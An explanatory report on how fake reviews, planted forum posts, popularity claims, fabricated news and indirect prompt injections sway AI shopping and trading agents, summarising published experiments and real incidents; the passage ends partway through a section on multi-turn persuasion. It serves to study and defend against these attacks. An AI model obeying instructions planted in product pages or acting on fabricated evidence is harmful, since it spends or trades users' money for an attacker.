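# How fake reviews, posts and endorsements manipulate AI agents that shop and trade

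## How shopping and trading agents use what other people say

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a payment card or a brokerage account. It reads content and then acts for a user, for example by buying a product or placing a trade. Much of that content comes from strangers. A shopping agent reads star ratings, customer reviews and forum threads, while a trading agent reads news stories and social media posts. *Social proof* is evidence about what other people chose, bought or praised, such as ratings, sales counts, testimonials and upvotes.

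Almost anyone can post a review or comment, including a fake one. *Astroturfing* means posting coordinated content made to look as if it comes from many independent people. Human shoppers and investors have faced it for years, but with agents, a fake review can now lead to a payment without any person having looked at the review.

Researchers described how fake reviews could mislead shopping agents before these products were on sale. Agents can now spend real money. *A Trembling House of Cards?* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent into perception (what it takes in), a "brain" (the model that reasons, plans and remembers) and action (the tools it uses). It then describes a hypothetical shopping agent whose user wants a cheap, comfortable T-shirt. Sellers flood the shop with fake praise for poor shirts and add words like "Best Seller" to the descriptions, and the agent recommends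 those shirts.

### A purchase, step by step

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers' AI agents make purchases with its credit card. The sample requests that Robinhood (2026) published included one for a "5-star rated, durable dog toy" costing no more than $30. This request leaves the choice of product entirely to the agent.

The agent first turns the request into a search query and sends it to a shop or a search engine. It gets back a list of products with titles, prices and star averages, ordered by the shop's ranking software. The agent opens a few listings and may also look for a magazine round-up or a forum thread about toys for strong chewers. Software around the model then copies the text of each page into the model's *context*, which is everything the model takes in before it produces its next output. The context for the dog toy might now contain the following.

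| Text in the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The agent's developer |
| The request | The user |
| Product title and description | The seller |
| Star average and number of ratings | The shop's software, which counts whatever ratings customers' accounts have left |
| Written reviews | Anyone whom the shop allows to post |
| A "best seller" label | The shop, if it is a real badge; the seller, if it is only words in the title |
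| Forum threads, blogs and round-ups | Practically anyone |

Next the model compares the candidates. It can read the price and rating on the page, but it cannot test how long the toy would last with a dog. For durability, it has only the claims of the seller and of reviewers who say they own the toy, and the reviews are likely to determine its judgment.

Finally, the agent pays. With Robinhood's card, it uses a virtual card number. The customer sets a spending limit on that number and decides in advance whether to approve each purchase by hand.

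In practice, an agent repeats this sequence of reading, deciding and acting many times within one task. It decides which listings to open based on their titles and star averages, so a fake rating can influence it before it has read any reviews.

### A trade, step by step

In another sample request from Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer asks the agent to look at news, "social sentiment" and recent price quotes for the ticker ROAR, and to build a bull case (that the share will rise) and a bear case (that it will fall). A customer could also tell the agent to buy if the bull case looks stronger.

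The agent reaches the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications connect to outside services. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools the agent can call. One returns live quotes for up to 20 shares, and another returns the customer's holdings and buying power. A third simulates an order and gives warnings, and a fourth places it. None of the listed tools supplies news or posts, so the agent would have to find those through its own AI platform's web search.

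The texts a trading agent reads differ in who can write them. Price quotes come from the market, and a liar can alter them only by trading. Company announcements and newspaper stories come from organisations with something to lose. Anybody with an account can write posts on X or Reddit, which make up much of "social sentiment". The agent uses all of these to decide whether to buy and how much, then calls the tool that places the order.

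Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, put the same process into a formula:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

Here π is the agent. The market snapshot m holds the day's prices, trading volume and technical indicators, and x is the text, drawn from news, social media, company fundamentals and sometimes analysts' comments. The action is to buy, sell or hold. The last two outputs are the prices at which the agent would later close the position to secure a gain or limit a loss. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only post in public, and so can influence the agent only through x. The attacker cannot change m and does not know which model the agent uses or what its instructions are.

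### Why an agent should listen to strangers at all

Agents would serve their users badly if they ignored reviews and posts. An agent that ignored ratings could not carry out the dog-toy request, which requires a high rating. More generally, it would have to rely on the description from the seller, who wants to make a sale.

Honest reviews are good evidence because the reviewers have used the product and there are many of them. In a hypothetical example, 5% of the people who review a sturdy dog toy report that it broke, against 40% for a flimsy one. An agent finds twenty reviews of a toy, and one of them mentions a break. If the reviewers wrote independently of each other, this result is about 770 times as likely for the sturdy toy as for the flimsy one. Real reviews are messier, since people with strong feelings may post more often and a reviewer's dog may be smaller than the user's. Still,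 few other sources could give an agent so much information so easily.

But this calculation only works if the reviews are independent. If the seller wrote all twenty, they add almost nothing to the description, which the seller also wrote.

Trading agents similarly have good reason to act on what others report. Past prices do not reflect this morning's events, and a genuine report that a chief executive has been arrested is a reason to reconsider the company's shares at once. Wang and Saxena point out that a fabricated report of the arrest is just the kind of input the agent is instructed to act on. They also argue that nobody can tell the fake from a similar, real breaking story by its content alone. That may be slightly too strong, because a careless forger might contradict known facts, although a careful one can avoid doing so.

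### False evidence and injected instructions

*False evidence* is a fabricated claim that the agent accepts as fact and that does not instruct the agent to do anything. For example, a seller supplies false evidence by paying people who have never owned a toy to report that it survived a year with a large dog.

An *indirect prompt injection* is an instruction to an agent, planted in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. The same seller could use the product description to tell AI shoppers to ignore the other listings and order this toy.

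An agent misled by false information is still trying to do what its user asked, while one that follows planted instructions is obeying someone else. The difference matters in practice because Wang and Saxena's trading agent mostly withstood planted instructions but was much easier to sway with fabricated news.

Under the definitions above, planted text is false evidence if it only makes a claim and an injection if it gives an instruction, whether or not people can see it. Mo and colleagues describe a message about a 50% discount hidden in the background of a product image, where people will not notice it. They call this a covert injection, but here it counts as false evidence because it gives no instruction.

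### What an attack success rate measures

Experiments on deceived agents usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which planted content produces the outcome the study counts as a success. Studies differ, sometimes widely, in what they count.

Wang and Saxena first run their agent on ordinary data and record its decision. They then add the fabricated text, run the agent ten times, and count the runs in which the action or quantity differs from the recorded decision. They count any change because any change can be worth money. For instance, someone who expects a fake story to make agents sell can bet against the share beforehand. They report the direction of the changes separately.

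Other studies might count only the outcome that the attacker wanted. For example, an attacker might post bad news to make an agent sell a stock when it would normally buy 100 shares. Suppose that in ten runs the agent sells four times, holds three times, buys only 60 shares twice, and buys 100 once. The attack's success rate is 90% if any change counts, but 40% if only sales count. Both rates are correct, but they can't be compared directly.

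Measuring an attack's effect also requires knowing what the agent does without one. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their output is. Wang and Saxena recorded the ordinary decision at temperature 0 and ran the attacks at 0.1. They left take-profit and stop-loss prices out of the comparison so that small random shifts in them would not count as changes, but a random shift in the number of shares would. In shopping experiments, the agent may already like the attacker's product. If it picks the attacker's toy in three runs out of ten without fake reviews and in five out of ten with them, the fake reviews account for two of the five purchases.

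### What agents may do on their own in late 2026

Brokers give agents more freedom than most shopping services do. Inskip (2026) reviewed 14 brokers in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* and found that seven run their own MCP servers for outside agents, all launched in 2026. Their rules on approval vary widely.

At Robinhood, the agent trades only in a separate account, but it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The company tells customers that an agent can place trades without their confirmation if they have asked it to act without approval. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals "turned on by default", but Inskip found that this applies to the agents built into Robinhood's own app. For outside agents, trade approvals are off by default, and some customers do not have the setting yet.

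Under the standard arrangement in Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, the agent only drafts an instruction, and the customer reviews and submits every order. In October 2026 the firm added Autonomous Trading, which doesn't require the customer to confirm each order. The agent trades inside an "AI Partition", a sub-account that holds only the cash the customer moves into it, and the agent cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. To qualify, customers must pass a 12-question test or first approve at least ten of the agent's trades over two weeks. The firm warns that anyone who links a browser-based agent instead gives it full control of the account, with no limits.

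Public.com customers can connect an outside agent to the broker's server or use one of the company's own agents. In *Using the Public Hosted MCP Server*, the company reminds customers that orders from outside agents use real money. To use one of Public.com's agents, the customer describes a strategy in plain language, checks the resulting workflow and approves it once. After that, Inskip reports, the agent trades without announcing the trade first or waiting for confirmation. Most of the sample strategies in *A technical guide to prompting Agents on Public* (2026) respond to prices, which a false post cannot change directly. But in March the company listed scanning financial media and social signals as "coming soon", and gave the example of a stock "rumored to join the S&P 500".

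Shopping services commonly require users to approve each purchase. OpenAI launched a payment system for its agents on 13 November, at first for US subscribers to its Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents pay without access to the card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September, can compare products after the user has closed the app. Each purchase still needs separate approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse can check out at shops that run on Shopify, but Amazon blocks it, according to *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026). Robinhood's credit card, by contrast, lets customers switch manual approval off.

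Requiring the user's approval at checkout prevents unwanted spending better than it prevents choices based on fake reviews. A shopper who approves a dog toy knows the product and the price, but to find out that its reviews were fake, they would have to repeat much of the work the agent was meant to save them.

Shopping agents still handle little spending. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites a *New York Times* report that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had handled $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier. AI advice influences much more spending than agents handle themselves. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that Amazon's own shopping assistant supported $12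 billion in additional sales in 2025.

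## How fabricated reviews and posts are made and reach an agent

A fake review can influence an agent only if it gets into the agent's context. Someone has to write and post it, and a search has to return it. Language models have made fake reviews easy to write, so the harder part now is getting agents to find them.

### The trade in fake reviews

Sellers were buying fake reviews long before language models could write them. Around 2020, many recruited reviewers for their Amazon products in private Facebook groups, which had an average of about 16,000 members. A member bought the product and left a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, averaging about $6. The seller's main cost was the product, which sold for $33 on average. Because the reviewer had bought the item, Amazon labelled the review a "Verified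 Purchase".

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, studied about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers this way. In their surveys, Amazon shoppers knew roughly how common fake reviews are but were poor at identifying which products had them. The researchers simulated the market with and without fake reviews and estimated that the fakes cost consumers about $0.24 on balance, or 1% of the median purchase price. The harm was much larger in a simulation where shoppers trusted every review, because general suspicion gives real shoppers some protection. An agent that takes reviews at face value would lack this protection. The simulations also suggest that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it removed all fake reviews, so its incentive to do so is weak.

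Language models make fake reviews cheaper to write, but if a shop accepts reviews only from buyers, a dishonest seller still has to give products away. Forums, blogs and social networks require no purchase, so another fake post there can cost almost nothing. The savings are therefore largest where an agent has the least reason to believe that the writer owns the product.

### Can anyone spot a generated review?

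In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and language models can recognise fake reviews. They picked 25 genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products at random. OpenAI's o1 model wrote another 25 from product details, with instructions to imitate habits that the researchers had measured in real reviews. The two sets did not differ significantly in length, star rating, number of mistakes or any other feature that the team compared. The fakes averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36, but with only 25 reviews in each set, the comparison could have missed sizeable differences.

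The researchers showed all 50 reviews, in random order, to 288 UK adults, who labelled each one real or fake and rated their confidence. Seven leading models of early 2025 then did the same task three times each.

| Judge | Real reviews recognised as real | Fakes recognised as fake |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 36% |
| OpenAI o1 (which wrote the fakes) | 100% | 1% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 9% |
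| Qwen2.5-Max | 87% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 31% |

People correctly judged whether a review was real or fake 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. Their average confidence was 67%, and those familiar with language models were no more accurate. No model was right more than 50% of the time. Most models labelled nearly every review real, and o1 identified a review it had written as fake once in 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 caught the most fakes, but it also labelled most of the genuine reviews fake.

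People distrusted glowing reviews, so they were better at catching fake praise than fake complaints, but they also rejected a lot of genuine praise. The models, by contrast, tended to treat long, detailed reviews as authentic, which is a poor test because a language model can write a long review as easily as a short one.

Labelling every review real would be right more often outside the experiment, where fakes are a minority. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study that estimated that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. If the true share were exactly 10%, a model that labelled every review real would be right 90% of the time but would miss every fake.

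Newer models may do better at this task. But even a perfect detector of AI writing would not show an agent which reviews to believe, because honest buyers may use a chatbot to polish true reviews and people who have never used a product can write false ones by hand. The judges in this study also saw each review alone, whereas a shop can check the reviewer's account activity. The researchers recommend verifying purchases instead. That would stop people from posting generated reviews in bulk for free, though the Facebook groups show that sellers can buy verified reviews too.

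### Where the fakes go

Fake reviews raise a marketplace listing's star average and review count, which can affect where the shop's software ranks the product. Products whose sellers recruited fake reviewers on Facebook moved up Amazon's search results when the recruiting began, and they stayed there for weeks. An agent that opens only the first few listings would be more likely to open theirs.

Posting on a forum gives a fake review an existing audience. Reddit is among the sources chatbots cite most because people regard it as a place for unfiltered opinions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). A comment added to a popular thread also benefits from the thread's existing search ranking.

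A seller who publishes a blog or a comparison page, such as "best vacuum cleaners", controls every word of it but has to get agents to find it. *Generative engine optimisation* is the practice of writing pages so that AI search tools will retrieve and cite them. Much of it is ordinary marketing. Earlier research cited in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that authoritative language, quotations and statistics affect whether a source appears in an AI's answer, and a false page can include all three.

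Social feeds matter most to trading agents. Shopping agents may also use them, including video platforms. But the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested read only the text around a YouTube video, such as its title and description.

### Retrieval as a gate

A fake can affect an agent only if a search returns it. An attacker can't know how each user will phrase a question or what searches the agent will run, and Zhang and colleagues tested how much this protects users. They used three open-source *deep-research agents*, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which turn a question into many web searches and write a report with cited sources. The agents ran on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model and answered 176 questions in 11 topics, such as antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and which cryptocurrency to buy.

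Pages on sites where users post the content made up 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of these were on Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-posted page that came up for two or more questions. In the topic comparing two vacuum cleaners, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions. Different wordings led to different searches, but the search engine often returned the same popular pages.

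The researchers then simulated an attack without posting anything online. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words praising a fictional product or service to the short preview that the agent received. The agent's chance of naming the fictional product is then a product of two probabilities:

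P(named) = P(page retrieved) × P(named, if page retrieved)

| Agent | Page retrieved | Product named, if page retrieved | Product named, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column is a better measure of what users would see than the middle column, the 38–51% highlighted in the paper's abstract. No agent named the product without retrieving the altered page. When the researchers altered three pages per topic instead of one, retrieval rose to 66–88% and the overall rate of naming rose to 33–46%.

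Which pages agents retrieved depended heavily on the topic. Questions about cancelling a Comcast contract often led to the same forum threads, while those about weight-loss supplements led to almost no recurring user-written pages. Once agents had retrieved the altered page, plausibility mattered. They named a fictional roadside assistance service in 45–100% of runs, but a fictional cryptocurrency in 0–30%. The researchers suggest that an unknown cryptocurrency makes the model more sceptical.

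In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, and the planted text made up at most 4% of the words they retrieved. They still named the product in 30–53% of the runs in which they retrieved the planted text. A further test used 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from real forum posts. The wider range of questions made it harder for planted text to reach the agent, which retrieved it in 21.5% of runs. The agent mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

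The experiment made the attack easier in some ways, because the researchers picked their pages after watching the agents' own searches and no moderator could delete the planted text. It also made the attack harder by always putting the text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. The results come from a small, older model that wrote reports and did not make purchases.

Commercial agents differ in how much they rely on user-written pages. In answers to the same 176 questions, such pages received 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, against 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either system, because that would have meant posting false content on the live web. The low figure for OpenAI's agent suggests less exposure to fabricated posts, but citations show only part of what an agent has read.

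### Incidents in the wild

Companies are already trying to get planted posts into AI answers. In spring 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these products were spamming the forum to influence chatbots (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

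Reddit now uses language models to find brands that plant fake conversations, according to Vivek's *Reddit's AI is hunting brands that dress marketing slop up* (2026). MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day. These reports are good evidence that people are attempting manipulation on a large scale, but they don't show how many AI answers changed as a result.

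In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake stores in ChatGPT's shopping results, as TechSpot's *PSA* reported. Some of them imitated the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley, which had stopped trading independently. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*, researchers suspect that scammers deliberately planted content for language models to pick up, but this is unconfirmed. A scammer may just have built a convincing site that a search engine then found.

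Building such a site has become easy. The security firm Netcraft counted 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands (cited in McCarty Carino, 2026).

In a larger test that followed shortly before Black Friday, the company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy 151 brands, whether those brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4% (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). These sites impersonated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the user. Podqi wrote the questions, but the risky sites were already online, so real shoppers could have received the same answers.

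Questions about smaller brands and regional websites produced more of these answers. This fits the idea that retrieval controls which pages reach the agent, because a fake store has less competition when few genuine pages answer the question.

Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that more than 18% of the answers in Podqi's research pointed to "fraudulent or invalid" websites. GeekWeek's *AI poleca fałszywe sklepy. Klienci nie wiedzą, że są oszukiwani*, a Polish report, restates this as 18% pointing to fake stores. The lower figures are the better guide to fraud because the 18% includes invalid addresses, which waste shoppers' time but don't expose their card numbers to theft.

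A person who gets a bad link from a chatbot still has to act on it before losing money, but an agent with a payment card could act on it itself. Just before Black Friday, CBS News warned in *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* that shopping agents often cannot tell copied stores from real ones.

### Demonstrations by researchers and journalists

In other cases, people planted a falsehood to see what would happen. Landymore also recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a study in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the tools mostly did not pick up the researchers' posts on other topics. It probably helped that there were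 no genuine pages about the invented concept to compete with the posts.

The marketing agency Fractl invented a company, and AI models recommended it in up to 100% of test runs, ConsumerAffairs reported in September 2026. That was the highest rate in the experiment, and a marketing agency has an interest in showing that AI recommendations can be influenced. Fractl also found that about half of the recommended brands changed when it asked the same question twice, so a single answer is weak evidence.

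These demonstrations cover only what an AI tells its user. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, also tested what agents buy. Nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 shopping runs. The rate varied widely between models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus never bought it.

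## How ratings, popularity claims and endorsements change what a shopping agent buys

Agents often bought fake deals in Manic's Christmas-shopping test, but a purchase alone doesn't show whether the agent responded to the price, the star rating, the description or the product's place in the list. To separate these influences, researchers change one at a time.

### Isolating a single cue

A typical experiment starts with two products that are as alike as possible. The researchers add one sentence to one listing, such as a claim that the product is a best seller, and ask the agent to choose. They then repeat the trial with the sentence on the other listing, in case the agent prefers one product for some other reason. They also swap the order of the listings, because language models often favour the first or last option. If the agent picks the product with the sentence in 80% of these trials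 instead of 50%, the sentence must have caused the difference.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models with ABxLab, software that edits web pages before an agent reads them. The agent viewed two product pages in a mock shop and put one product in the cart. Under one product's title, the software added one of ten sentences, such as an expert endorsement, a best-seller claim or an offer of free shipping. In the first round, the paired products could differ by up to 10 points out of 100 in rating and by up to 50% in price. Later rounds used pairs with equal ratings, then pairs with equal ratings and prices. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials and also gave the first round to 30 people.

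The table shows, for some of the models, how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that the agent chose a product.

| Who chose | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence | Added sentence, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
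| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 9 | 1 | −6 |
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | not tested |

Ratings had the largest effect. A higher rating raised a product's chances of being chosen by 34 to 81 percentage points in 14 of the 17 models. Among people, it added 5 points, which could be chance in such a small sample. Many of the agents chose almost entirely by rating, and a small lead was often enough. Picking the better-rated of two similar products is sensible if the ratings are honest, but fake five-star reviews can manipulate an agent that relies this heavily on ratings.

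The added sentences had less effect when the products differed in other ways. In the first round, they shifted GPT-5's and o3's choices about as much as they shifted people's. Once ratings and prices were equal, the same sentences shifted both models' choices by around 50 points. These models seem to use selling claims mostly to break ties, which are common in marketplaces with many near-identical products. Across all models, the most effective sentence was a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick. The next most effective was an offer of a free second item, then the best-seller claim.

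Some models chose mainly by order. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the first product almost every time, so little else could affect its choice. When ratings were equal, most models tended to choose the product they had viewed second.

The user's instructions can outweigh all of these influences. When Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the added sentences had almost no effect. When they said the user valued them highly, the agents followed the added sentences nearly every time. Stated preferences about price and ratings had a similar effect. A request for a "5-star rated" dog toy, like the one in Robinhood's examples, therefore makes the agent rely even more on a number that sellers can inflate.

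### Small rating leads and places on the page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built ACES, a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. In one test, the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. An agent choosing at random would pick that listing 12.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 picked it about 85% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 about 71% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash every time. The older GPT-4o picked it only 28% of the time.

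A small number of fake ratings can create such a lead. If a product has 100 ratings that average 4.3 stars, 17 fake five-star ratings would raise the average to 4.4.

In the main ACES experiment, the researchers shuffled the products at random and also varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They created 500 such pages for each of eight product types, and then fitted this model to the agents' choices:

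P(agent picks product j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

A product's score, U, is the sum of effects for its position, labels, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. Because the pages were randomized, each effect estimates how much that feature itself changes the score. Higher ratings, more reviews and an "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised the score, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it.

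A product's position on the page also affected what agents chose. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference, and similar effects appeared when agents received a plain data list instead of a web page. The effect of position makes fake reviews more valuable to a seller, because they can also move a product up the shop's ranking.

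A model update can change these biases, so measurements of one version may not hold for the next. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top one.

### What a claim is worth in money

A choice rate can't rank strong claims, because no agent can choose a product more than 100% of the time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this by raising the price of the product with the claim until the agent stopped preferring it. They call this extra price the claim's *price-equivalent* (PE):

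PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

Here g is the extra price of the product with the claim, as a percentage, and S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent picks that product. When S(g) is one half, the claim exactly offsets the extra price.

The researchers made six pairs of fictional headphones or coffee machines. The two products in each pair had equal prices, ratings, rating counts and specifications. The researchers then added a claim to one product's description and tested eight price premiums between 0% and 26%. They tested each pair 24 times at each premium, which made 1,152 trials per claim. Each product carried the claim in half of the trials, and the product with the claim appeared first in half. The whole audit took 113,472 trials on seven models.

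One claim was that the product was the seller's best-selling model, with more than 10,000 customers. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with this claim in all 144 trials. It chose them less often as their price rose, and half the time when they cost 12.9% more. On a $130 pair, the claim was worth about $17 to the seller.

The researchers tested only eight premiums, so they estimated where the agent's choice rate crossed 50% by drawing a straight line between the results at the two nearest premiums. For example, if the agent chose the product in 53% of trials at a 12% premium and 33% at an 18% premium, the line would cross 50% at a premium of 12.9%.

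A choice rate can be a poor guide to how much a claim is worth. GPT-4o also chose a product nearly 100% of the time at equal prices when the added sentence was a dull fact, such as the presence of a serial number, but that sentence was worth only 2%. Six of the additions tested won at least 95% of the equal-price trials, and their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The two measures can also rank claims in opposite orders. A low-stock warning won 95% of equal-price trials and was worth 1.6%. In another test, one listing gave the share of buyers who kept the product and the other gave the matching share who returned it. The positive version won only 72% of the time but was worth 22.3%.

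Stronger popularity claims were worth more to GPT-4o, with a sharp jump between the claims of 1,000 and 10,000 customers. For headphones, a vague statement that the product was popular was worth 0.7%, and a claim of 1,000 customers was worth 1.3%. The best-seller claim with 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, and a claim to be the top seller with 100,000 customers was worth 21.4%. The pattern was nearly the same for coffee machines. The wording became stronger as the numbers grew, so it isn't clear which caused the jump.

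Growing from 1,000 customers to 100,000 takes a lot of work, but a dishonest seller can claim the larger number just by typing it. An agent might become suspicious if a seller claimed 100,000 buyers for a product with only 12 ratings, but the audit used only plausible claims, so it did not test this.

Expert endorsements could be worth as much as the largest popularity claims if the experts' field matched the product. On a coffee machine, an endorsement from coffee experts was worth 21.6%, but one from audio experts was worth only 1.9%.

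Models differed widely. The table gives price-equivalents for headphones and the results of a test of how much price affects each model's choices. It includes Jev, which outputs a probability for each option instead of text and which the researchers audited separately.

| Model | Chose the dearer of two identical products at +10% | 1,000 customers | Best seller, 10,000 | Top seller, 100,000 | Expert endorsement |
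|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1.3% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 0.4% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 1.0% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | 3.7% | over 110% | over 110% | 1.9% |
| Jev | 0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% |

A high price-equivalent can mean that the claim is persuasive or that the model pays little attention to price. In a simple version of the model behind the audit, S(g) = F(δ − λg), where δ is the pull of the claim, λ is the agent's sensitivity to price, and F is a rising curve that equals one half at zero. The crossing point is then

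PE = δ / λ

Nova Micro probably has a small λ, since it kept choosing products with popularity claims even when they cost more than twice as much, and it often chose the more expensive of two identical products. Claude Sonnet is the opposite case, since it usually chose the product with an expert endorsement when prices were equal but stopped choosing it as soon as it cost slightly more. A seller with a fake endorsement could still win many sales from Claude Sonnet at the normal price.

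The exact percentages are uncertain. Estimates for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% for one pair of headphones to more than 26% for another, and rewording the request changed the value of strong claims by up to about 8 points. The ranking of the claims varied less. The experiment also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and covered only two kinds of electrical goods.

In an earlier experiment with a complete shopping agent, a small popularity claim was worth much less. Shulman (2025), in *Nudging Our Future*, had OpenAI's Operator agent, which ran on GPT-4o, buy pencils costing more than $10 each. Two pencils tied for the best rating, and one had a badge for more than 500 purchases that day. At equal prices, the agent chose the pencil with the badge in 16 of 20 runs. When that pencil cost one cent more, the agent chose it in 7 of 20 runs, compared with none of 20 when the more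 expensive pencil had no badge. At 50 cents more, the badge had no detectable effect. Twenty runs is a small sample, but the result fits the audit's finding that modest popularity claims are worth very little.

### Longer lists and real listings

A user may ask a model for suggestions before buying. In *Bias Beware* (2025), Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues gave six models a list of ten fictional products and asked for recommendations. They changed one product's description at a time, shuffled the list and ran each test 100 times.

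When another AI model worked popularity claims into the descriptions of coffee machines and cameras, the share of answers that included a given product typically rose by 10 to 22 percentage points. A single sentence written by marketing experts raised it more, by 22 to 42 points for coffee machines. These figures leave out products that showed no significant change, so the typical effect across all products is smaller.

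Scarcity claims had the opposite effect. Products described as about to sell out usually lost 13 to 23 points, and those presented as exclusive lost even more. In the price audit, when prices were equal, GPT-4o usually chose the product with low stock, while Claude Sonnet chose it only 19% of the time. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research*, also found mixed results when they tested eight common promotional tactics on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the agents as they influence people. A dishonest seller who copies marketing aimed at people may therefore waste some effort, but ratings and large popularity claims are fairly likely to work.

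In one comparison, Filandrianos and colleagues either halved a product's price or left it unchanged and advertised a discount. The advertised discounts averaged about 26%, but they generally increased recommendations more than the real price cut did. This is worrying because the agent could see the actual prices of all ten products.

Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not clearly more resistant, and telling the models to focus on product features did not help much. The effects were weaker with real Amazon listings and appeared for fewer products. Popularity claims raised one laptop from 12% to 30% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, another from 2% to 13%, and a third from 12% to 32%. Real descriptions are longer and already full of sales talk, so one more claim stands out less. The large effects in simple two-product tests probably overstate what a single sentence would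 do in a real shop.

### Persuasion over several pages

Agents usually read many pages before they buy, which gives an attacker several chances to influence them. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told shopping agents to favour cheaper products that met the user's requirements. An attacking AI system then planted text in search results and product descriptions to make the agents prioritise something else, such as brand or premium quality. It could adjust the text in response to the agent's behaviour over up to 15 turns.

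In one example, the user wanted a quick-drying T-shirt for less than $70. The agent bought a $13.71 shirt when it saw the ordinary pages and a different $49.99 shirt when it saw the altered ones. The second shirt was still within budget, so the user might never notice.

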